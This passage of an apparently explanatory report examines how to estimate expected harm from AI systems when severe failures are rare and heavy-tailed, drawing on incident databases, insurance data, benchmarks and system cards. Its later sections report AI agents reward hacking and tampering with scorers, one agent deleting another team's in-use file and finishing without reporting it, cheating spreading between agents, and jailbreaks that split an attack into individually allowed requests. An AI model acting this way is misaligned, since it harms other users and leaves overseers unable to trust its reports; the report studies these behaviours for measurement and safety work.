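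Adding one more way to fail, with a tiny probability ε and a severity of M/ε, raises the system's expected harm by M. If ε is small enough, n uses will almost never include the new failure, so the data will look the same as before and the method will still give a limit below M more than 5% of the time. Those limits are now too low, so the method isn't a valid 95% method.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) state in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that when losses can't be negative and have no known maximum, a valid 95% upper limit on the average loss must be infinite at least 95% of the time. This holds for any system and any sample size.

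Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, suggests imagining an extreme value that occurs with probability 1/n², where n is the sample size. For a test of 10,000 prompts, that probability is one in 100 million, so the test has about a one in 10,000 chance of including the value. If a failure this rare has a severity of 10 billion units, it adds 100 units to the expected harm of every use.

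Collecting data until the results look convincing doesn't help either, because the version of the theorem in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) already allows the tester to decide after each observation whether to continue. The tester needs to know a numerical ceiling on harm, not just that the variance is finite or that some ceiling exists, because the extra failure in the proof also has a finite severity.

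The usual interval of two standard errors gives a finite limit, but not a valid one. If B's severe failure were the only way it could fail, 90% of tests with 10,000 prompts would record no harm. In those tests, the average and its standard error would both be zero, so the interval would run from zero to zero.

### Why a lower limit is still possible

A valid lower limit on mean harm exists without any assumption about the tail. A rare event could make it fail in the same way only by pulling the mean down with a large negative value, and harm can't be negative. Gat calculated such a limit for counts of violent deaths in 47 groups of households from a 2006 survey in Iraq. The average was 6.4 deaths per group. The normal approximation gave a 97.5% lower limit of 4.0, and two versions of Gat's method gave 2.3 and 2.8. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) gives methods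 for non-negative data that detect a high mean more often than earlier valid ones.

One severe failure in 10,000 prompts is enough to show that B's expected harm is high. If the tester defined severe failures in advance as those costing at least 10,000 units, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is at least 5 in a million. Expected harm is then at least 0.05 units per use, more than twice that of A. Testers can therefore prove from a sample that a system's expected harm is high, but to prove that it is low they need an assumption from outside the data.

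### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

The simplest such assumption is a known cap on the harm from one use. After a clean test, the upper limit on expected harm is 3/n times the cap. Bates and colleagues recommend methods for tests that recorded some harm. The cap could come from engineering, such as a spending limit or an agent's lack of permission to delete files. A limit on the developer's legal liability would cap what the developer pays, but not the harm to everyone else.

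Assuming a bound on the spread of harm also works, and it doesn't cap individual values. Bates and colleagues give an upper limit on average harm that requires a known maximum for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For B this ratio is about 287, and by their formula a tester who knew that would need around 250,000 prompts to get any finite limit. Estimating the ratio from the test gave valid limits for several heavy-tailed distributions in their simulations, but it is risky because the estimate from a typical test of B with 100 mild failures and no severe one would be about 10 instead of 287. *Can we have it all?* (2025) also avoids the impossibility result by restricting moments, which are averages of powers of the values, while allowing the values themselves to be unbounded.

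The tester could instead assume a shape for the tail. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of at least 1.5, mean severity is at most 3, and 10,000 prompts without a failure put an upper limit of 0.0009 units on expected harm per use. If the tester can assume only that the index is at least 1.1, the limit rises to 0.0033, and at 1.01 it is 0.03. If the index could be 1, there is no limit. A test with no failures can't narrow the range of possible indexes, so evidence about the index has to come from elsewhere, such as records of losses from earlier failures.

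## Whether harms from AI are heavy-tailed: records of past losses

A clean test can't show how bad severe failures get, so the tail index α for AI harm has to be estimated from losses that have already happened. The record of AI losses is short, and the losses in it are poorly measured. Other fields have longer records, and researchers there usually estimate α by choosing a threshold and fitting a power law to the events above it.

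### Wars, pandemics and the shadow mean

Taleb's book on fat tails includes work with Pasquale Cirillo on deaths in wars. A tail fitted to such data can be so heavy that it implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo instead use a "shadow mean", which caps deaths at the number of people alive but uses the fitted tail to account for wars worse than any on record.

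Let L be the smallest death toll included in the data and H the ceiling. The method converts each death toll y to

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

When a war's death toll y is far below the ceiling H, the transformed value z is almost the same as y, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H. The researcher can therefore fit an unbounded distribution to z, convert it back to death tolls and take the mean, which is always finite.

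As a hypothetical example, suppose a record holds 500 wars that each killed at least 10,000 people, the ceiling is 8 billion, and z follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7. The shadow mean is then about 1.7 million deaths per war. Half of all such records would have a sample mean below about 600,000, so the shadow mean is nearly three times a typical sample mean. The result depends heavily on α. The shadow mean is about 660,000 at α = 0.8 and 5.1 million at α = 0.6. Halving the ceiling has less effect, lowering the shadow mean from 1.7 million to 1.4 million.

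Taleb and Cirillo found that the shadow mean was well above the sample mean for real wars too. The main weakness is the historical data. Death tolls for old wars are unreliable, some wars are missing, and researchers have to decide which battles belong to the same war.

Taleb also classes pandemics as fat-tailed, and makes the general point that a growth rate and its outcome can belong to different classes of distribution. Suppose an outbreak grows to e^(rt) cases after time t, and the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, with parameter λ. Then

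P(cases > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−λ/t)

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of λ/t, so the tail gets heavier the longer the outbreak spreads unchecked. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, which limits how far the formula applies. Data on historical pandemics have the same weaknesses as data on wars.

### Blackouts and cyberattacks

Power companies record their failures much more carefully. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large events* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) uses six years of data from a utility in the northeastern United States. It groups power-line outages that overlapped in time into events, 558 of which had at least ten outages.

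For cyberattacks, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify incidents that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150 such incidents, linked to more than 5,000 claims. They report a power-law exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74.

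| What is counted | Sample | Tail index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line outages per event, one US utility | 558 large events | 1.3 | Confidential data; threshold set below the best-fitting one to keep more events |
| Customer minutes without power, same utility | Large events | 0.83 | Same utility, so not independent evidence |
| Line outages per event, four other US utilities | Initial calculations | 1.0 to 1.6 | Not yet tested systematically |
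| Victims per cyber incident | More than 150 incidents | 0.74 | Victim counts stand in for losses |

With a tail index of 1.3, the tail is so heavy that the variance would be infinite if blackouts had no maximum size. Ahmad and Dobson put the maximum at roughly 5,000 outages, compared with 1,540 in the largest blackout on record. Even with that limit, an index built on raw outage counts would need nearly 12 years of data to keep its relative standard error to 10%, while one built on logarithms would need just over two years.

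The first two rows also show that the tail index depends on the unit of harm. The same utility has an index of 1.3 for outages and 0.83 for customer minutes. The mean number of customer minutes would therefore be infinite if nothing capped the total. If harm is proportional to event size raised to the power b, a tail index of α for size becomes α/b for harm. Customer minutes have the heavier tail, as they would if larger blackouts also took longer to repair.

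For cyber losses, the correction may instead make the tail lighter. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier studies that found heavy tails in data breaches and ransomware, but also research showing that the loss per stolen record falls as breaches get larger. If financial loss grew only as the number of victims to the power 0.7, a tail index of 0.74 for victims would become 1.06 for money, and the mean financial loss would be finite. Victim counts were the best measure available to them, because insurance payments leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit.

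Their extrapolation to larger events is much less certain than the fitted index. They estimate that an incident 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would occur about every 206 years. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave a standard deviation of 621 years for that figure. They also predict an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. A separate catalogue of cyber catastrophes lists nine events of that size in the last 28 years, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues reply that most losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004 and that victim counts match economic losses only roughly.

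Wars, blackouts and cyberattacks all spread through connected populations or networks, so we would expect them to share this pattern. They are good evidence about AI harm only to the extent that AI failures spread similarly. Cyberattacks are probably the closest comparison, since they also spread through widely shared software.

### What AI incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Volunteers and experts submit reports, mostly from the media, and editors group them into incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes an incident there as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 incidents in the database.

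The same initiative runs the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to score the severity of each incident. According to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then scores those harms in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because the commentary had led to mistakes. The scores cover ten kinds of harm. Five are physical or economic: injury and death, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage and environmental damage. The other five are malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights, and harm to democracy. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

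*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. Each of the 1,498 incidents had separate direct, indirect and inferred scores for each kind of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) scored 1 and 10 (0.7%) scored 5. Direct scores leaned most towards the upper end for malicious content, followed by civil rights and privacy. They leaned least that way for environmental damage, where the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted one incident above 1.

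A heavy-tailed distribution would produce many negligible severity scores and a few catastrophic ones, but so would many other distributions. A tail index depends on the ratios between severities, but the scores only rank incidents, so a 5 could represent ten times the harm of a 2 or a thousand times.

The financial scores show how much this matters. At most 332 incidents scored above 1. If all of them did, and the loss needed for a 5 is R times the loss needed for a 2, a power law would give

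α = ln(332/10) / ln R

With R at 10, α is about 1.5. With R at 100 it is 0.76, and with R at 1,000 it is 0.51. The same scores are therefore consistent with either a finite or an infinite mean. The tracker's scale includes some quantifiable criteria, which could narrow the range for financial losses. But every loss above the top threshold scores 5, however large, and those losses determine expected harm under a heavy tail. Scores for different kinds of harm can't be pooled to enlarge the sample, because Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing across kinds.

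Giudici and colleagues treat the scores as ordinal for this reason. They also note that a high value on their combined index of "concentration" does not by itself indicate greater severity. Environmental damage ranks highest on the index, at 0.461, because almost all its scores are 1. By their formula, the index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same score.

The language model's scoring errors add to the problem. In spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's. Those scores used a scale of 0 to 10, which the AI Incident Tracker (2025) later replaced before rescoring every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. Even with good overall agreement, a few errors could distort the count of the most severe incidents,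 because there are so few of them. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 1% of the incidents with negligible financial harm, it would add about 12 false catastrophes to the 10 recorded ones.

Media coverage also distorts the sample before any scoring starts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared self-driving incidents in the database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, and allowing for reporting delays barely raised it. The researchers note that media reports leave out many minor events and overrepresent high-profile ones.

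When severe incidents are more likely to be reported than mild ones, the tail looks heavier than it is. If the chance that an incident gets reported rises with the square root of its severity, a true tail index of 1.5 appears as 1.0. The distortion would disappear above the level at which every incident gets reported, but nobody knows where that level is. Some large harms may also go unreported because they are spread thinly over many people.

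### Missing loss data in AI insurance

Insurers need records of losses in money, which would be far better evidence than severity scores, but they don't have them yet. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) state in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no records of settled claims for AI agents exist. They tested a pricing method on simulated customers, 1,000 real records of coding agents at work and a database of 10,037 security incidents. These tests can show whether the method works under its assumptions, but the severities come from assumed rules.

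One reason for the gap is how insurance policies are written. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither mention this risk nor charge for it. Insurers often don't ask customers how they use AI, so many insurers don't know how much of this risk they hold. The paper recommends a shared database of incidents and compulsory disclosure of severe ones. It also warns that old claims will be a poor guide to future losses, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

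Even for famous events, estimates of the loss can differ widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The catalogue that Henderson and colleagues used lists the economic loss as $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. With so few large events, an error of that size in one of them could noticeably change a fitted tail index.

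The limited data suggest that AI incidents are becoming less frequent but more severe. Trout and colleagues report that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period, the worst cases went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They conclude only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest ones. This is reasonable, since nobody has measured a tail index for AI harm and the case for a heavy tail rests on how such harms could arise.

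### How AI harm could become heavy-tailed

**Shared models.** Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect can affect thousands of businesses at once. Xu and colleagues show why an insurer can't escape this risk by adding customers. Let q be the probability of a shared failure in a given period, S the expected loss per customer if it happens and I the expected loss if it doesn't. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

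q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Suppose that each period has a 1% chance of a shared failure that causes every customer a loss of 100, and that other losses average 1 per customer. The expected loss per customer is about 2, and the standard deviation of the average loss stays near 10 however many customers there are. In 99 periods out of 100, the average loss will be close to 1, half the true expectation.

Each customer's loss could still be modest in such an event. The total is large because many customers are affected at once, so its tail depends on how many of them one defect can reach. Scoring each reply separately would show many small failures but not that they came from the same defect.

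One failure can also set off a cascade of others, for example when an agent passes bad data to other agents that act on it. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − m) failures, which is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As m approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a power law with a tail index of 0.5, a standard result on branching processes. Small changes in how tightly systems are connected can therefore greatly change the size of the largest losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a related claim, based on normal accident theory, that severe incidents are inevitable over time in systems this complex.

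People also react to cascades in ways that tend to stop them. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread between companies in 2017. As word got around, companies that had not yet been hit shut down their own computers. A power law fitted to small events would miss this effect if people react mainly to large ones.

Someone who misuses AI to attack software can harm everyone who runs that software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If an attack spreads by itself, the growth formula for pandemics also applies to it. So far, though, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the vast majority of recorded malicious incidents as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A scam can take no more from a victim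 than that person can pay, but an automated operation can reach many victims.

**Irreversible actions.** If a company can undo an agent's mistake, the loss is usually limited to the repair and the delay. If it can't, the loss is the full value of whatever was lost or destroyed. Xu and colleagues multiply the other factors in their risk score by a measure of irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. They note that the same action can be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another. Irreversibility removes a limit on losses, though it doesn't create a heavy tail by itself. Severity then depends on the value of the assets the agent can reach.

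### A lognormal tail, and harms with bounded costs

Even a record with a few very large losses may not follow a power law. When Henderson and colleagues compared distributions on resampled data, a lognormal fitted the cyber incidents slightly better than a power law on average, though the difference was not significant. They chose the power law partly because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

A power law and a lognormal are hard to tell apart over a limited range of sizes. A power law has the same tail index everywhere, while the effective index of a lognormal rises as events get larger. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of severity, each tenfold increase in size raises the index by about 2.3/σ², or 0.37 when σ is 2.5. With 150 events spanning one or two tenfold increases, this change is easy to miss. The difference matters greatly beyond the range of the data, where a lognormal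 makes the most extreme events much rarer than a power law does.

However, the distinction matters less for someone averaging measured harm. A lognormal with σ = 2.5 has a finite variance, but its standard deviation is about 23 times its mean. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean would take around 52,000 failures.

A much stronger objection to the heavy-tail argument is that many AI errors can do only a little harm. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening at most, and a wrong code suggestion usually wastes a few minutes if the programmer reviews it before use. An ordinary average is fine for such errors. If no failure can do more than M times the mean harm, estimating that mean with a standard error of 10% of the mean takes at most 100 × (M − 1) failures. When M is 20, that is 1,900 failures, which a large service could collect quickly.

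One system can also produce both kinds of harm. When Ahmad and Dobson divided the blackouts by cause, the tail index was 0.50 for weather and 1.03 for trees, but 2.51 for all other causes, which is high enough for a finite variance. The weather figure is rough because it comes from only 29 events. Still, the division suggests that a practical approach for AI is to average the routine failures, whose harm has a known limit, and separately analyse those that are irreversible or can spread.

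## How benchmarks and system cards report failures

Testers can analyse the worst failures separately only if they record how severe each failure was, and few published tests include this information. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. They coded each benchmark by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how its scores relate to harm in the world. They judged the quantification using probabilistic risk assessment, a safety engineering method that describes a risk by the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences.

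Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those (7% of the total) justify the levels by pointing to earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Even the justified levels may only rank failures, because, as Yu and colleagues note, it is often unclear whether neighbouring levels are equal steps in harm, a problem the AI incident scores share.

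The researchers treat their counts as trends rather than exact measurements because hand coding involves judgement. But coding errors could hardly explain a gap as large as 14 to 210.

Rare failures also get little attention. The review classes 170 of the benchmarks as covering risks developers already know about, mostly with prepared prompts, and only two as testing for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Nearly all (198) include an acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

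### Weighting failures by how common each request is

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts about violence and self-harm gives both the same weight, even if real users ask about one far more often. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that type

The result estimates the share of all queries, including harmless ones, that are harmful requests the model doesn't refuse. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Its refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the query shares come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results don't match their inputs.

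| Type of request | Share not refused | Share of real queries | Published result, per million queries | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 |

Exchanging the last two query shares reproduces both published results, so the researchers probably swapped them, though it isn't clear from the table alone whether they did so in the table or in the calculation. Their text compares hate speech with violence, and the published results differ by a factor of about 160, while the printed inputs give a factor of 22. The general point holds whichever order is correct. The model refused more than 80% of requests of every type, yet the most frequent type of unrefused request is 800 to 1,000 times as common as the rarest.

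The weighting improves the estimate of how often failures happen, but it leaves out severity. Self-harm comes last in the table, although one bad answer to a suicidal person could lead to their death. The worst requests may be so rare that their calibrated frequency is close to zero. Suppose one query in 10 million asks for help with a biological weapon, and a model complies with 5% of these requests. The calibrated frequency is 5 in a billion, far below anything in the table, but those answers could still account for most of the expected harm.

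Yu and colleagues do include severity in a second illustration, which estimates one platform's yearly liability for copyright infringement at about $13,600. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that are relevant attacks (1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and damages of $31,591 per case.

However, they label the damages figure as a mean on a logarithmic scale, so it would be a typical award, not the average. Their high-severity figure, two standard deviations higher on that scale, is $2.9 million. If awards are lognormal, the average works out to about $406,000 and the yearly liability to about $175,000. The researchers offer only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but using the typical award instead of the average would make it too low by a factor of 13.

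### The error bars in one system card

AI developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains a typical pooled safety score. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), this harmless response rate was 94.67% (±0.73%). On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, it was 99.53% (±0.08%). The table gives the corresponding error rates for Fable 5.1 and three earlier models.

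| Model | Error rate without a system prompt | Error rate on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 moves from last of these four to nearly level with the best. Both columns exclude the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as real-time monitoring.

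The ± covers sampling noise, or how much the rate would vary if Anthropic drew different prompts of the same kind. If it is a 95% interval and the prompts are independent, ±0.73 points corresponds to about 3,600 prompts and ±0.08 points to about 28,000. In that case, the true error rate on such prompts without a system prompt is probably between 4.6% and 6.1%.

Like Assistant B's error bar, that range doesn't reflect how severe the failures are. It also doesn't account for kinds of request missing from the prompt set, failures too rare to appear in a test of this size, or consistent mistakes in grading.

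Error bars of this kind are also unreliable near 100%. On child safety, Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a harmless response rate of 99.90% (±0.15%) without a system prompt, a range that extends past 100%. Opus 5 gets 100% with no error bar, although the rule of three would give an upper bound on its failure rate even with zero observed failures.

### How a pooled rate can exaggerate harm

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's error rate was 1.67 percentage points higher than Opus 5's, or nearly 50% higher in relative terms. According to Anthropic, most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection, then described how to make injecting safer.

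Anthropic deliberately grades these responses strictly to see more kinds of potential failure. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, and some may have reduced harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports a rate slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of responses about illegal substances. In both cases, a reader who assumed that harm rose in proportion to the drop in score would probably overestimate the increase.

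Pooling also hides how concentrated a change is. If each of the 16 areas supplied the same number of prompts, the error rate for illegal substances must have risen by at least 13 points to produce more than half of the gap. If the model had instead begun to help with 2% of requests about biological weapons, having helped with none before, the pooled rate would have fallen by only 0.125 points, well within the ±0.73.

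For longer conversations, Anthropic reports each risk area separately and warns against comparing scores across areas, since the grading rules differ. These results are more useful because they show that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, did worse than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance, although its overall performance was similar.

Strict grading is also a problem for Yu and colleagues' suggestion to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk. A strictly graded test made up entirely of harmful requests can easily give a higher failure rate than ordinary use would. When Yu and colleagues weight the four rates in their table by query share, each falls at least 16-fold.

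### Cheating rates across developers

Each developer chooses its own prompts and grading rules, so scores from different system cards are hard to compare. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, runs the same tests on models from many developers. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's check while violating the task's purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

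OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the tracker's figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as an upgrade of the model in the September card. Differences this large matter. If cheats were equally severe on average for every model, Astra's cheating would cause about a tenth as much harm as Neon's.

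The scores don't show whether failures are equally severe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A run in which an agent tampers with a scorer also counts as cheating and adds just as much to the cheating rate.

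The average over scenarios also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few of them. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in all 25. If the one scenario involves deleting shared files, a company could prevent most of the first agent's harm by withholding permission to delete, but it would have no such simple remedy for the second.

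*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives one reason to track even trivial cheating, which is that it points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic research, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A cheating rate may therefore give early warning of severe failures, but it can't measure their probability or the harm they would do.

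The rate can also change sharply with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test in which no agent sees another cheat would miss most of this cheating, and would also miss that cheats come in clusters and that one can lead to many more.

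Reported failure rates depend on the denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Before the models were told not to cheat, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average, so that is about 15% of all attempts. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, which also have different denominators.

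Measuring low rates also requires a very accurate judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or a language model to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs will more than double the measured rate.

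Some public data records how severe failures were but not how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* uses a language model to sort 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents by the harm done. It classes 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody knows how many uses these reports came from, so we can't calculate a failure probability from them.

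### The case for capability thresholds

Developers can reply that they don't judge catastrophic risk by a pooled rate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for the most serious risks, uses capability thresholds, which describe the abilities a model would need to make a catastrophe plausible. A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

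To test for this, Anthropic has specialists try to plan catastrophic scenarios using an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed. They rate how much the model helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the plan is, from 0 to 3. Claude Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 for help, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic treats the model as past the lower threshold and judges it to be below the higher one.

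This method has two advantages over an error rate. It starts from the severe outcome, so thousands of minor failures can't hide the ones that matter. It also avoids much of the problem of rare events, because testers take a version of the model that seldom refuses and ask it directly for dangerous help. A model that lacks the ability to help with a new weapon can't do so, however many people ask. A capability limit therefore works like the caps on harm discussed earlier, which make it possible to put an upper bound on expected harm.

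Anthropic also grades jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) by severity. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Two outside companies sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 cybersecurity prompts, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak with the highest grade.

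In ten sessions, testers at one of the companies, Trajectory Labs, split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A tester who scored each of Fable 5.1's replies separately would still have recorded no failures. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, so the added harm may be small.

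Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the wider argument about catastrophic risk. It claims, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) is low. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Its stated limitations include the possibility that some misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

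### Where the reply falls short

A capability threshold is most reassuring about models below it. Once a model passes it, safety depends on how often the safeguards fail, and testers are again estimating a small probability of an enormous harm. Gray Swan found that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries against Astra or 11 against Neon. A success in this test is still a long way from a usable weapon, and a developer may notice and block a persistent attacker. The expected harm depends on these further steps, which neither a capability threshold nor a jailbreak success rate measures.

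Verbal risk ratings can cover a wide range of probabilities. Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible. A reader could take that to mean one chance in 1,000 per year or one in 100,000, a 100-fold difference in expected harm. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents, but gave no figure for the size of the change.

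The decisions also rest heavily on judgement. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such assessments will "ultimately be a function of vibes", but considers most of the resulting decisions good. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model is below the higher biological threshold, but asks what result would have put the model above it.

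Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision in September to place Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for automated AI research. One of Anthropic's reasons was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. By November, according to Mowshowitz, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled.

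A more basic problem is that thresholds for weapons and automated research don't cover the many severe harms that fall well short of catastrophe, such as a deleted production database or the death of one user after bad advice. Anthropic reports child safety separately, which helps with one such area, but the result is still a share of acceptable responses. If severity is heavy-tailed, harms between minor and catastrophic can account for much of the expected harm.

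The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the rules that its compliance framework covers. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but only for systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects. The estimates can be in words or numbers, so a developer can follow the code without calculating expected harm.

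## Experiments that estimate the probability of rare failures

Severe failures rarely appear in ordinary tests, so their probability is hard to estimate. Most tests sample only one answer to each prompt. But a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior an evaluation can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A language model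 trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
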